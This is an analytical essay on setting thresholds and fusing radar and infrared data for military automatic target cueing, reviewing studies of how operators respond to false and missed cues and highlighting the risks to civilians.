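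likelihood ratio > odds against a target × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If the odds against a target are 499 to 1 and a miss is as bad as a false cue, the detector should cue only on scores at least 499 times as common among targets as among non-targets. If a miss is 100 times as bad, a ratio of about 5 is enough. Assuming that the invented detector's scores follow bell curves, its low threshold is right when a miss is about 76 times as bad as a false cue, its high threshold when a miss is about five times as bad, and its very high threshold when a false cue is twice as bad as a miss. Lowering the threshold slightly would add about 76 false cues per extra target detected at the low threshold, about five at the high one, and about one for every two extra targets at the very high one.

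Rarity by itself calls for a stricter threshold. If targets become ten times rarer and the consequences of misses and false alarms stay the same, the required likelihood ratio rises tenfold. People who value a rare target highly tend to want a low threshold, but lowering it makes sense only if each missed target has also become much more serious.

The rule also implies that a cue that only just passes the low threshold has about a 1.3% chance of being right, although cues at that threshold are right 15% of the time on average. If the display draws the same white box around every cue, the operator can't tell the weakest ones from the rest. A cut-off of 0.5, common in evaluations of neural detectors, is right only if a missed target and a false alarm are equally harmful and the scores are calibrated.

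There is no agreed measure of the harm from either error, and the harm falls on different people. A false cue takes up the operator's time, and the crew may have to stay exposed for longer while someone checks it. If the check fails, people in or near the marked vehicle may be killed. A missed launcher endangers everyone within range of its missile. A designer who leaves civilians out of the calculation, or counts a false cue only as a few lost seconds, will get a lower threshold from the same formula.

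Designers have other reasons to prefer more alarms. A missed target in an acceptance test is plainly a fault of the product, while false cues take up the operator's time. An operator can also discard a false cue but may never look at an unmarked target. De Maio and Becker's trial supports this last point. Twelve Apache helicopter pilots searched simulated infrared scenes, with or without automatic cues, and listed the targets they found. They missed only 42 of 3,095 targets, but more than half of those they missed with the aid had never appeared on their screens, because the software had not marked them and the pilots had not called up that part of the scan. Lowering the threshold reduced the number of targets that never appeared.

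### Why a threshold for search is unfit for approving fire

In a search, a false cue that the operator recognises wastes a few seconds. When the cue leads directly to an attack, the same error can kill people who had nothing to do with the launcher. Both the cost ratio in the rule and the threshold are therefore completely different.

Suppose a commander treats attacking a non-target as ten times as bad as letting a target escape. The rule then allows an attack only if the object has at least a 91% probability of being a target, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5,000. Only about six of the invented detector's 20 targets would meet that requirement. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.6 in 100,000, and confirming such a low rate would take a very large number of test objects. The calculation also relies on the far end of a bell curve, where real scores are least likely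 to follow the curve.

Even with a stricter threshold, the software's output would not be an adequate basis for firing, because the score contains no evidence of allegiance or intent. The number ten is also invented, and commanders cannot meet their legal duties to civilians by choosing a number to represent harm to them.

A low search threshold is defensible because people are supposed to examine each marked object using evidence that is not in the score. If they approve the marks at a glance, the search threshold becomes the firing threshold in practice. In the example, 100 of the 118 approved objects would then not be targets.

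### How many false alarms operators can absorb

The cost rule assumes that 100 false cues do exactly 100 times as much harm as one. This does not hold for operators, who have limited time and may start to ignore a system that is usually wrong. Several early studies therefore looked for the number of false alarms at which cueing stops being useful.

See and colleagues summarise a 1986 US Air Force simulation by Jauer, Quinn and colleagues, in which operators without automatic cues designated the correct target in a radar image with a probability of 0.67. Cueing software that produced three false alarms per image left this probability unchanged. With one false alarm per image it rose to 0.90, and with none to 0.93, but the difference between 0.90 and 0.93 was not significant. Jauer and colleagues recommended that designers aim for one false alarm per image or fewer.

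Fulkerson's 1980 trial tested one, four or eight false cues for each true one (a cue precision of 50%, 20% or 11%) and led to a more generous limit of four. The support for that limit is weak, because results with four false cues did not differ significantly from those with one or from those with no cueing. Cueing with four false cues per true one could therefore have a real benefit or none.

See and colleagues combine these and later studies into a rule of thumb that cueing should have a hit rate of at least 70% and no more than four false alarms per image. That is hard to reconcile with Jauer's result, in which three were already too many. The images, targets and tasks differed, so the two findings could both be right, but given the disagreement, "four per image" shouldn't be written into a specification as a human limit.

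A limit on false cues per image also depends on how many images contain a target. In the easiest of Fulkerson's conditions, a volunteer who checked two boxes was certain to see a target. If only one image in 500 contained a target, the same rate of one false cue per image would give the operator about 500 false cues for each true one, far more than in any of Fulkerson's conditions.

### What ratings and simulated cues leave out

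In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) asked how good a recognition system would have to be before users saw tactical value in it. They emulated a system that placed symbols on infrared images, with a hit rate of 30, 50, 70 or 90% and 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 or 0.167 false alarms per square degree. Combining these levels gave 16 systems, each with 30 displays. According to See and colleagues, the observers rated each processed image and then compared it with one that showed where the targets were.

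The raters gave all 16 systems some tactical value, but none scored much above 60 out of 100. Only two scored above 50, and both had the lowest false-alarm level (no more than one false alarm per display), with hit rates of 70% and 90%. A second experiment added an even lower level of 0.067 false alarms per square degree, but ratings were no higher than at 0.167. Once false alarms were that rare, raising the hit rate improved the ratings more than reducing false alarms further.

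This finding helps a buyer choose between two finished systems, but an engineer can't use it to set the threshold of one. Becker and colleagues set the hit rate and false-alarm level independently, so they could raise the hit rate from 70% to 90% without adding false alarms. With real software, lowering the threshold to get the same increase moves the system along its ROC curve, so false alarms rise too. In the invented example, they increase tenfold.

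Ratings are opinions that carry no penalty for being wrong, and they can also miss large practical differences. De Maio and Becker's pilots needed 258 seconds in view of the enemy to search a scene by hand, but 37 to 61 seconds with the aids, because the sensor scanned automatically and they could review the results behind cover. The pilots noticed the shorter exposure, but they rated only the aid that combined infrared with radar clearly higher than manual search for tactical value. The infrared-only aid saved about as much exposure.

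De Maio and Becker came closer to testing the threshold itself by comparing hit rates of 60 and 90%. At the higher hit rate, the infrared-only aid averaged 19.8 false alarms per scan instead of 3.6, and the combined aid averaged 4.5 instead of 0.6. Pilots took longer to complete their target lists with the lower threshold, which gave the 90% hit rate, even though they dealt with each object faster on average, because rejecting a rock takes less time than labelling a tank.

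Much of that delay came from the display. It showed the 18 highest-ranked detections as small pictures that pilots could accept or reject with one touch. For any others, they had to step through a scan of 92 separate frames. False alarms therefore caused much more delay when they pushed real targets out of the top 18. De Maio and Becker concluded that designers should fix the display before looking for the best threshold. Even their worst condition had only 0.07 false alarms per square degree, less than half the level that Becker, Hayes and Gorman's observers had found acceptable. A rate that is acceptable in a single view can therefore still cause problems over a whole scan.

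The cues in that trial were also simulated. A random draw decided separately for each object whether the software marked it, and the experimenters raised the false-alarm count by placing more rocks, dead trees, wrecked vehicles and cows in the scene. Real false alarms are not independent, because they cluster along a treeline or recur on every pass over the same wreck. Most of the false targets that the pilots accepted were wrecked vehicles, the objects most easily confused with real targets. Ten false cues on wrecks are therefore likely to do more harm than ten on cows, but they count the same in a simple total. The simulated infrared images also had high thermal contrast, and over 98% of targets were found in all conditions, which left little room for the threshold to show any effect on accuracy.

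Simulated scenery adds a further difficulty even when the algorithm is real. Ratches reports that an Army recognition algorithm detected similar shares of targets in synthetic and real images but had very different false-alarm rates. He suspects the backgrounds caused this, because synthetic terrain evidently contains different target-like patches from real terrain. An engineer who sets the threshold on synthetic images could get the expected hit rate in the field and still badly misjudge how many false cues the operator will face.

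## Combining radar and imagery

Radar and infrared cameras make partly different mistakes. A boulder with a strong radar echo may be no warmer than the ground around it, and a patch of warm sand that resembles a vehicle in an infrared image reflects little of a radar pulse. Checking one sensor against the other can therefore remove many false cues while losing fewer targets than a stricter threshold on either sensor would. Combining them also provides good measurements of distance from the radar and of direction and shape from the camera, though only the radar works through cloud.

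### One sensor directs the other

The simplest way to combine the sensors is to use them in turn. In the F-15 scheme for hunting Scuds, radar maps of increasing resolution were to direct the infrared pod. According to See and colleagues, the F-15E's radar could make ground maps in eight sizes, from 80 nautical miles across down to 0.67. For the programme, engineers added a mode that covered only 0.33 nautical miles, or about 600 metres.

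This arrangement suits both sensors, since the radar covers ground quickly and the camera has to examine only a few places in detail. Engineers can also build and test each stage separately and don't need large sets of paired images for training. However, the camera never examines a target the radar stage has missed. If each stage passes 90% of the targets that reach it, 81% get through both.

The infrared images also come later than the radar images. On the Florida test flights, the aircraft collected radar images from 17,000 feet until it was ten nautical miles from the vehicles. It then descended to 10,000 feet and recorded infrared images until it passed overhead. The delay did no harm because the vehicles were parked, but a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour from the centre of the smallest radar map would leave it in less than half a minute. See and colleagues tested their volunteers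 on the radar images alone, so their experiment did not measure how much the infrared images would have helped.

### Fusing raw data, features or decisions

Sensor fusion combines data or decisions from several sensors into one estimate of which objects are present and where they are. Engineers can do this at three stages of processing.

In raw-data fusion, a single detector processes both images. It might be a neural network that receives the radar and infrared values for every point on the ground. The detector can then use weak evidence that neither sensor's own software would have reported. But it needs many paired images for training, and the two images must line up almost exactly, or the detector will combine a vehicle's echo with the heat of the road beside it.

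Feature fusion first reduces each image to measurements such as length, outline or distance, then passes them to a common classifier. Distance is especially useful with camera images, because a seven-metre vehicle one kilometre away fills the same angle as a 14-metre vehicle at two kilometres. De Maio and Becker explain that a system with only an infrared sensor gets a coarse distance, from a laser pointed at the centre of the frame or from triangulation, and may therefore match an object to the wrong stored template. A radar distance for each object rules out many of these mismatches.

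In decision fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the software combines only their results. This is the easiest way to join equipment from different manufacturers, and the system can keep working with one sensor if the other fails. The rule for combining the results strongly affects both detections and false alarms. Suppose each detector marks 90% of targets and 1% of other objects, and their errors are independent. If the software requires a mark from both detectors, it marks 81% of targets and 0.01% of other objects. If it accepts a mark from either, it marks 99% of targets and about 2% of other objects. Both rules miss a target that falls just below the threshold on both sensors, although its two scores together might justify a cue. Passing on calibrated scores instead of yes-or-no results avoids that loss.

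### Matching a radar detection to an object in an image

All of these methods depend on knowing that the radar and the camera have detected the same object. *ATR-UMMIR* (2025), which presents a dataset of visible and infrared images taken from drones, describes accurate alignment of the two images, or registration, as a prerequisite for fusion.

Uneven ground is one reason registration is difficult. A radar places an echo by its distance. A hilltop is closer to the aircraft than the ground beneath it, so the radar places it too near if the terrain is assumed to be flat. A camera places an object along a line of sight, and a line that touches the hilltop reaches the assumed flat ground beyond it. If both sensors look down at 45 degrees and the assumed ground height is ten metres too low, the radar places a vehicle ten metres too near and the camera places it ten metres too far away, so one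 vehicle produces two marks 20 metres apart. At ten degrees, the radar's error shrinks to about two metres, but the camera's grows to 57.

Differences between the sensors' clocks cause similar errors. A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 11 metres a second, so a two-second difference puts its radar and image positions 22 metres apart.

Software usually pairs a radar detection only with image objects inside a search area whose size depends on the expected errors. Suppose the standard error of the position in each direction is 10 metres for the radar and 20 metres for the camera. The difference between the two positions has a standard error of about 22 metres in each direction, so a search circle needs a radius of 55 metres to include 95% of the correct pairs. The three vehicles in Florida (the launcher, the confuser truck and the communications van) generally stood within about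 46 metres of one another. A circle around the launcher's radar detection would therefore usually have contained all three, and the software could not have told them apart by position alone.

Matching all the objects at once works better than repeatedly matching the nearest pair. For example, two vehicles on a road might have radar marks at 0 and 40 metres and image marks at 30 and 70 because of a constant error of 30 metres. The closest marks are the radar mark at 40 and the image mark at 30, which belong to different vehicles. If the software matches them, the two remaining marks are too far apart to match, and the display shows three vehicles. A program that minimizes the sum of the squared distances over all pairs matches both vehicles correctly. It must also be able to leave an object unmatched. ATR-UMMIR has 78,409 labelled objects in its infrared images and 77,753 in the visible ones,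 so at least 656 infrared objects have no visible counterpart.

Software can also align whole images by their content, but this is hard with radar. *TAR* (2026) names differences in brightness, texture and local pattern between radar and optical images as the main obstacles. *Multi-Expert Learning Framework with the State Space Model* (2025) suggests that images with one-metre pixels may be harder to align than those with ten-metre pixels, because a window with the same number of pixels covers less ground and may contain fewer distinctive textures.

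The training data are another weak point. The review *Multimodal Remote Sensing Image Registration* (2026) lists collections of radar and optical images ranging from hundreds of pairs to more than 650,000. The compilers of the largest drew on existing collections and had to realign the images. *SOMA-1M* (2026), which offers over 1.3 million pairs aligned to the pixel, also reports low alignment accuracy in earlier datasets. Many of the images are also too coarse for vehicles. SEN1-2, a widely used collection of 282,384 pairs, has ten-metre pixels, so a Scud launcher would cover barely more than one. Another, OSdataset, has one-metre pixels but pairs radar images from a Chinese satellite with optical images from Google Earth. Roads and buildings will match, but a truck in one image may have left before the other was taken.

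### What a second sensor adds to the odds

The rule for updating the odds after one cue extends to two sensors:

odds after both = odds before × likelihood ratio of the first × likelihood ratio of the second

At its low threshold, the hypothetical detector produced 18 true and 100 false cues. If a second sensor examines these cues and passes 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, about 16 true and 10 false cues remain, a precision of 62%. The second sensor's likelihood ratio is 9 (0.90 ÷ 0.10), so it raises the odds that a cue is true from 18:100 to 162:100. Raising the first detector's threshold could also have reduced the false cues to 10, but only 14 true cues would have remained.

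The multiplication is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent among targets and, separately, among non-targets. For example, if the first sensor wrongly marks an object, that must not make the second more likely to mark it too. This may be roughly true of radar and infrared for boulders and tree stumps. It is much less plausible for a civilian truck, whose metal corners return a strong radar echo and whose engine gives off heat.

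Suppose half of the 100 false cues are on civilian vehicles, and the second sensor passes 80% of these but still only 10% of the rest.

| | First sensor only | Second sensor, independent errors | Second sensor, shared confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cues | 18 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| False cues on rocks and trees | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| False cues on civilian vehicles | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Cue precision | 15% | 62% | 26% |

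The second sensor now passes 45% of the false cues overall, so its likelihood ratio is only 2. A program that still multiplies the odds by 9 would report a 62% chance of being right for cues that are right about a quarter of the time. Eight out of nine of the remaining false cues are also on vehicles that may have people in them, which makes them the worst ones to get wrong.

Adding a third sensor with the same weakness hardly helps. If it also passes 90% of true cues, 80% of civilian vehicles and 10% of other clutter, precision rises only to 31%, whereas the formula that assumes independence would give 94%. All three sensors can flag a bus because each responds to large, warm, metal objects, so their agreement is weak evidence of a launcher.

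Engineers can detect this problem by measuring the second sensor's error rates on objects that the first has already marked. A separate test over ordinary countryside would consist mostly of easy rejections and could well produce the misleadingly high ratio of 9. Engineers also need to check for shared misses in the same way. A launcher among trees may be hard for both sensors to detect, and a rule that accepts a mark from either would then find fewer extra targets than the calculation predicts.

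### Infrared with millimetre-wave radar

Millimetre-wave radar uses wavelengths of a few millimetres, so its antenna can be small enough to fit on a helicopter or missile. Armies have long wanted to combine it with infrared sensors, but the early studies measured the benefit of doing so less directly than their titles suggest.

*Multi-Sensor Feature Level Fusion* (1991) describes Rockwell International's attempt to combine infrared images with data from a 94-gigahertz radar and a laser radar. Too few paired recordings were available during development, so the engineers ran their recognition software on infrared images with simulated radar distances. In one set of narrow-view images, the software found 497 of 834 targets (60%), with 114 false alarms in 449 images. It correctly chose among five vehicle types for 47% of the targets it found. When people drew the boxes around the targets by hand,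 which removed detection errors, it chose correctly for 56%.

In a second set, the software identified 67% of 210 targets correctly when choosing among five models, but only 43% when choosing among ten. It labelled 29% of M163 anti-aircraft vehicles as M113 personnel carriers. The M163 is a gun mounted on an M113 chassis, so an accurate distance, which fixes an object's true size, does little to distinguish them. Rockwell published no results for the same images without the simulated distances, so the gain from adding them cannot be calculated. Its final test set included real radar data, but the government scored that test and the company's report omits the result. Four years later, Hamilton (1995) still described fusion as a plan, in which the radar would first supply detections and distances and only later contribute to recognition. Hamilton's results were for infrared alone and assumed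 an accurate distance.

De Maio and Becker compared a fused system with an infrared-only one in their simulator trial with Apache pilots. With the fused system, pilots completed their target lists over 50 seconds (about 20%) sooner and accepted slightly fewer false targets. However, the experimenters had set the fused system's lower false-alarm rates in advance.

De Maio and Becker produced the difference by placing fewer non-target objects in the fused system's scenes. Those scenes had one or five, depending on the threshold, while the infrared-only system's had six or 22. The fused system therefore never had to reject a wrecked tank that infrared alone would have marked, and pilots had fewer chances to accept a false target. The 50 seconds are a fair estimate of how much time such a reduction in false alarms would save a crew, but the trial could not show whether combining radar and infrared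 can achieve that reduction. De Maio and Becker expected fusion to help most when targets are close in temperature to their surroundings, which they could not test with high-contrast scenes.

### DARPA's threat-warning system

A system from DARPA, the US military's research agency, has attracted more attention, partly because it used the operator's brain activity to help detect threats. DARPA started the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System in 2008 to help soldiers on watch. A 120-megapixel video camera covered a 120-degree field, and software selected parts of the image that might show a person or vehicle. An operator viewed about ten of these pictures a second while wearing a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity. The computer searched the recordings for the P300, a response that occurs when a person notices something unusual, sometimes before being aware of it.

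According to DARPA's announcement, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), the camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. With the operator, the number fell to five an hour, and the system recognised 91% of targets. Adding a commercial ground radar raised detection to 100%.

DARPA measured the drop in false alarms without radar, so the radar cannot be credited with it. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the version with radar. If that version accepted a detection from either the radar or the camera, the radar would have added its own false alarms to the five. HRL Laboratories' *DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)* (2011), a statement from the developer, reports a recognition rate above 90% but no false-alarm figures.

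The percentages in the press need similar care. MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012) reports that false alarms fell from 35% to 0.2%. These figures match 810 and five false alarms an hour divided by 2,304, the number of "target events" per hour that DARPA gives. If these events were real targets, one appeared every 1.6 seconds. Even if they were everything the software selected for review, the test seems to have been much busier than a normal watch. *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* reused recordings from the project, and one clip in ten showed a target. At a post where one real threat appears each hour, only about 15% of alarms would be right with five false alarms an hour, though that is still a far higher share than with 810.

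The most convincing part of the result is that the operator could dismiss the birds and swaying branches that had triggered the software. However, MIT Technology Review reported that a participant reviewed recorded footage, which is less demanding than a night on watch. Devi Parikh, a computer scientist who was not presented as part of the project, also warned there that P300 signals may vary enough to require training or individual adjustment.

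### Radar with optical images

Recent work on fusion mostly uses neural networks and satellite images. *Towards Robust Optical-SAR Object Detection under Missing Modalities* (2025) addresses the problems that arise when a network expects both a radar and an optical image but one is poor or missing. One of its two test sets pairs radar images of oil tanks with optical images that have artificial fog added. The other has 21,115 image pairs showing bridges, harbours, oil tanks and playgrounds.

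These tests are useful for studying fusion in bad weather, but the objects are large and don't move, so two images taken on different days can still show the same bridge. Fusing images of a launcher is harder because it covers few pixels, may have moved between the images, and resembles other trucks. Artificial fog also doesn't affect how the images align, whereas on a real flight bad weather may force the aircraft to collect them at different times or from different heights.

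SOMA-1M also includes tests of using radar to remove clouds from optical images and of translating images from one sensor into the style of the other. The results can look like photographs, which makes them easier to read. But any vehicle that appears under a removed cloud comes from the radar data and from what the network learned about typical scenes, so the picture can't serve as an independent check on the radar.

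### How fusion fails

Misregistration can cause a correct cue to be rejected. If the radar finds a launcher but the camera points 50 metres to one side, the infrared software reports empty ground, and the fused estimate falls because of evidence about the wrong place. Unlike random errors, which scatter in all directions, an alignment error usually displaces many objects in the same direction, so crews and engineers can check for it using fixed points such as road junctions.

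Software links successive detections into a track, its estimate of one object's path. If it fails to match the two sensors' detections, one vehicle gets two tracks, and a commander may count two launchers where there is one. Duplicate tracks tend to move in parallel at a constant distance. Swapped tracks are more dangerous. When a launcher and a civilian truck pass each other on a road, the software can switch their tracks, so that each track follows the other vehicle. The label "launcher", which may have been well supported ten minutes earlier, is then on the truck. A sudden change in speed or measured length can reveal the swap, but if both vehicles travel at similar speeds, the display may look normal.

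When cloud blocks the camera, the correct likelihood ratio is 1, because no observation has been made. Software that counts the missing confirmation as a rejection instead uses a ratio of one ninth, since the second sensor in the example fails to pass 10% of true cues and 90% of false ones. Cloud alone would then lower the probability of a target from 15% to 2%. Partial fog is harder to handle because the camera still produces images and the detector still scores them, but the scores separate targets from clutter less well than in clear air. A sudden fall in confirmed cues across a whole area suggests that the sensor has changed, since the targets are unlikely to have all left at once.

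Old data cause errors when the software records the time a message arrived instead of the time of the measurement. After five minutes at 40 kilometres an hour, a vehicle can be anywhere within 3.3 kilometres of its last known position, an area of up to 35 square kilometres. A fresh infrared image of the old position may show a different vehicle, and fusion would then combine a launcher's radar echo with another vehicle's heat signature. The software should therefore treat the position estimate as less certain as it ages, and widen the search area or drop the match.

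Fusion software can also count the same observation twice. A radar aircraft might report a cue to two headquarters, each of which passes it on as its own. If the software multiplies by the ratio of 90 a second time, the probability rises from 15% to 94% although nobody has looked at the object again. The same error can occur when a radar image is translated into an optical one and the software treats the result as a separate observation. Confidence that grows without a new measurement is a warning sign. The remedy is to attach the original sensor and time to every report so that the software can recognise copies.

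A correctly calculated probability can hide a disagreement between the sensors. Suppose one object has a likelihood ratio of 30 from each sensor, and another has 9,000 from the radar but 0.1 from the infrared camera. The product is 900 for both, so with starting odds of 1 to 499 each has a 64% chance of being a target. A display with one fused symbol would draw them identically, although the sensors mildly agree about the first object and contradict each other about the second. The contradiction may arise because the radar has found a metal shed, the camera has pointed at the wrong spot, or the launcher's engine has been cold for hours. An operator who can see the disagreement knows to check the alignment and the infrared image first.

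## How operators respond to cues that are sometimes wrong

Even good software with a second sensor will produce some false cues and miss some targets. An operator can make either error worse by accepting a false cue or by neglecting ground the software has not marked. Psychologists therefore distinguish two forms of dependence on an aid. Compliance is acting on a cue, and reliance is relaxing when there is none. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) credits the distinction to Meyer's work in 2001 and 2004.

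### Acting on a cue and relaxing without one

A simple formula shows how the two habits affect the result:

share of targets found = H × a + (1 − H) × u

Suppose the software marks 90% of targets, and the operator confirms 95% of the marked targets and finds 60% of the unmarked ones alone. Together they find 91.5% of the targets. If the operator becomes so sceptical of cues that they confirm only 80% of marked targets, the total falls to 78%. If the operator instead stops searching unmarked ground and finds only 10% of unmarked targets, the total falls to 86.5%. When the software marks only half of the targets, neglecting unmarked ground does more harm than scepticism. The total falls from 77.5% to 52.5% with neglect and to 70% with scepticism.

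False alarms mainly reduce compliance, because operators who have checked many empty cues respond to the next one late or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Misses mainly reduce reliance. Operators who know that the software overlooks targets keep searching the image themselves, which helps them find those targets but leaves less attention for their other work. However, Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, cite a 2007 experiment in which frequent false alarms also reduced reliance, apparently because people lost trust in the whole system.

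Automation bias is relying too heavily on cues or on their absence. Accepting a wrong cue is an error of commission, and overlooking a target because no cue appeared is an error of omission. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use "automation bias" only for errors of commission and call errors of omission "complacency". Attentional tunnelling, in which cues draw the eyes away from everything else, can cause omissions even in operators who don't particularly trust the software.

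Trusting a system too little can be as deadly as trusting it too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Radar images with and without boxes

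The experiment with the Florida images is one of the few to test both good and bad cues on real radar data. Each of the 12 volunteers saw the same 180 images twice, once with four boxes and once with none, in separate blocks. On average the boxes did not improve performance. With or without them, the volunteers found the launcher in 79% of the images, had a d′ of 1.8, and took about 5.5 seconds to give a correct answer. Yet their average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 out of 6 with the boxes. This is a benefit according to See and colleagues, because crews need confidence in difficult conditions. But higher confidence without higher accuracy is a risk if it leads an operator to skip a check.

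The averages conceal large differences between the three kinds of cueing, each of which covered 60 images.

| Boxes on | Open ground | Treeline | Scattered trees | All sites | Time for a correct answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 5.5 s | 4.1 |
| No vehicle | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% | 8.3 s | 3.9 |
| Launcher and confuser truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% | 5.0 s | 4.7 |
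| All three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% | 4.2 s | 4.7 |

See and colleagues conclude that having only false cues is worse than having no cues, and that cues work best when most of them mark vehicles. The difference between 71% and 79% and the longer search time were both statistically significant, but the corresponding drop in d′ from 1.8 to 1.6 was not.

This conclusion depends on a questionable comparison. The 79% without boxes appears to be an average over all 180 images, whereas the 71% comes only from the 60 images in which the algorithm marked no vehicle. A launcher that the software missed may also have been harder for people to see. The volunteers also saw those 60 images in the condition without boxes, and their score on them would be the right baseline, but See and colleagues do not report it.

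The published averages are consistent with the boxes having no effect. If they had none, scores on the three groups of images would have been 71%, 80% and 88% without boxes, which averages 79.7%, almost exactly the published baseline. The alternative is that the harm from bad cues happened to cancel the benefit of good ones.

The results for individual sites do not settle the matter. On open ground, all 12 volunteers found the launcher every time when no vehicle had a box, so those images can't have been difficult for people. The treeline images may have been. The experimenters had only 87 original images and 11 mirrored copies to fill the 180 trials, or about 11 different images for each combination of site and cueing, so a few unusual scenes could have shifted any of these figures.

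If the boxes did cause the differences, a buyer can calculate how often the software must succeed for cueing to break even. Let p be the share of images with boxes on all three vehicles, and let all the other images have only false boxes. Accuracy equals the unaided 79% when

88p + 71(1 − p) = 79

This gives a break-even share of p = 8/17, or about 47%. Below that share, operators would do better without the software. The break-even share depends heavily on the quality of the remaining boxes. If the successful images had boxes on only the launcher and the truck, with an accuracy of 80%, it would be 8/9, or 89%.

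The baseline problem also affects this calculation. Suppose the volunteers would have scored 73% without boxes on the images where the algorithm failed, and 80% on those where it marked all three vehicles. The false boxes would then have lowered scores by two percentage points and the correct ones would have raised them by eight, so the break-even share would be only 20%. The 47% figure therefore only illustrates the method and should not go into a specification.

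A box on the confuser truck may have done more harm than boxes on trees. Among the scattered trees, when the software marked both the launcher and the truck, volunteers chose correctly in 53% of images, compared with 63% without boxes. Yet they answered faster (5.7 seconds instead of 8.6) and were more confident (4.3 instead of 3.1). When no vehicle had a box at that site, they were about as inaccurate (51%) but took 14.5 seconds and were less confident (2.5). They evidently recognised that something was wrong with boxes on trees, but not with a box on the wrong vehicle. Volunteers who erred when both vehicles were marked probably chose the truck, but See and colleagues do not report which objects were chosen by mistake.

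### Analysts who knew how often the cues were right

*The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment that avoided the baseline problem by giving each set of cued images its own comparison set. The participants were 12 expert radar image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. The experimenters planted 10 to 18 objects from the MSTAR collection, some targets and some distractors, in background images and arranged the targets according to common combat doctrine. Red rectangles served as cues. Before each block of 12 images, the experimenters told the analysts whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the rectangles were on real targets. This percentage is cue precision, although Setter and colleagues call it reliability. For comparison, the analysts also examined a mirror image of every scene without rectangles.

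The table shows the analysts' own average hit and false-alarm rates. A lower criterion c, calculated here from those averages, means that an analyst is more willing to say "target".

| Stated cue precision | Hit rate, without → with cues | False-alarm rate, without → with cues | Criterion c, without → with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.6% → 71.0% | 17.7% → 27.3% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| 50% | 69.1% → 68.6% | 23.6% → 23.3% | 0.11 → 0.12 |
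| 33% | 65.9% → 52.4% | 25.8% → 20.8% | 0.12 → 0.38 |

The analysts marked more objects, both real targets and distractors, when they believed that most cues were right than when they believed that most were wrong. With cues of 33% precision, they found only about half of the targets, although they had found two thirds of them unaided in the mirror images. Setter and colleagues conclude that the stated precision changed the analysts' criterion for marking an object, not their ability to tell targets from distractors.

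The evidence that operators shifted their criterion is stronger than the evidence that their ability stayed the same. The printed values for sensitivity (d′) rise from 1.58 to 1.79 with the 80% cues, fall from 1.49 to 1.43 with the 50% cues, and rise from 1.08 to 1.33 with the 33% cues. The column of differences gives these changes the opposite signs, so the best cues appear to have reduced sensitivity. This is because that column subtracts the aided value from the unaided one, while the columns for hits and false alarms subtract the unaided value from the aided one.

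For the 33% cues, the average rates also imply that d′ fell from about 1.06 to 0.87, whereas the table shows a rise. This does not prove a printing error, because the average of 12 individual d′ values need not equal the d′ of the average rates. It remains unclear whether the worst cues helped or hurt. Setter and colleagues found no significant effect of precision on d′, but a test with 12 analysts could easily miss a moderate effect.

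The analysts' caution about the worst cues may have been reasonable. If more than a third of the objects were targets, a cue that was right only a third of the time was evidence that the marked object was not a target. Setter and colleagues do not report the share of targets or give separate results for marked and unmarked objects, so it is unclear whether the analysts rejected marked objects, neglected unmarked ones, or both.

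Other laboratory work, described as previous research in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), suggests that operators become more willing to say "target" when the aid does and less willing when it does not, but that both shifts are smaller than they should be.

People can lose much of the benefit of a good aid by using it inefficiently. McCarley (2020) gave volunteers an aid with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 that also stated how certain it was. A person with a d′ of 1.5 could in theory reach √(1.5² + 3²), or about 3.4, by combining their own judgement perfectly with the aid's, provided the errors of the two were independent. The volunteers performed close to the level of the least efficient strategies that McCarley modelled, and used the aid less well than pairs of people use each other's judgements.

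### A gunner with other work to do

The Israeli analysts and the volunteers in See and colleagues' study could give the images their full attention. Chen and Terrence, at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied operators who had other tasks as well. In a simulated armoured vehicle, 24 students looked for hostile soldiers and civilians while also operating a ground robot and answering spoken questions that simulated conversation with fellow crew members. A red dot on the display and a vibration at the waist indicated the direction of a possible hostile soldier. The students also had to report civilians, who were never cued. Each student completed three drives of about 15 minutes, with ten hostile soldiers and ten civilians in each.

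For half the students, the aid cued all ten soldiers on each drive but also gave eight false alarms. For the other half, it missed eight of the ten soldiers but gave no false alarms. Chen and Terrence describe both aids as 60% reliable because they also count the times when an aid correctly gave no cue. The first aid had a hit rate of 100% and a cue precision of 56%, while the second had a hit rate of 20% and a precision of 100%. An operator would need to check every cue from the first aid but could trust it when it gave none, whereas an operator with the second could trust every cue but would need to search everywhere else.

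Averaged over the three drives, students found 66% of the hostile soldiers with the false-alarm-prone aid and 55% with the miss-prone one. For civilians, they found 36% with the false-alarm-prone aid and 49% with the miss-prone one. The theory predicts this pattern if misses make people search the scene for themselves, but Chen and Terrence found no significant overall difference between the aids. They did report that students who said in a questionnaire that they could easily focus and switch their attention found more soldiers with the miss-prone aid, while those who rated themselves lower found more with the false-alarm-prone aid.

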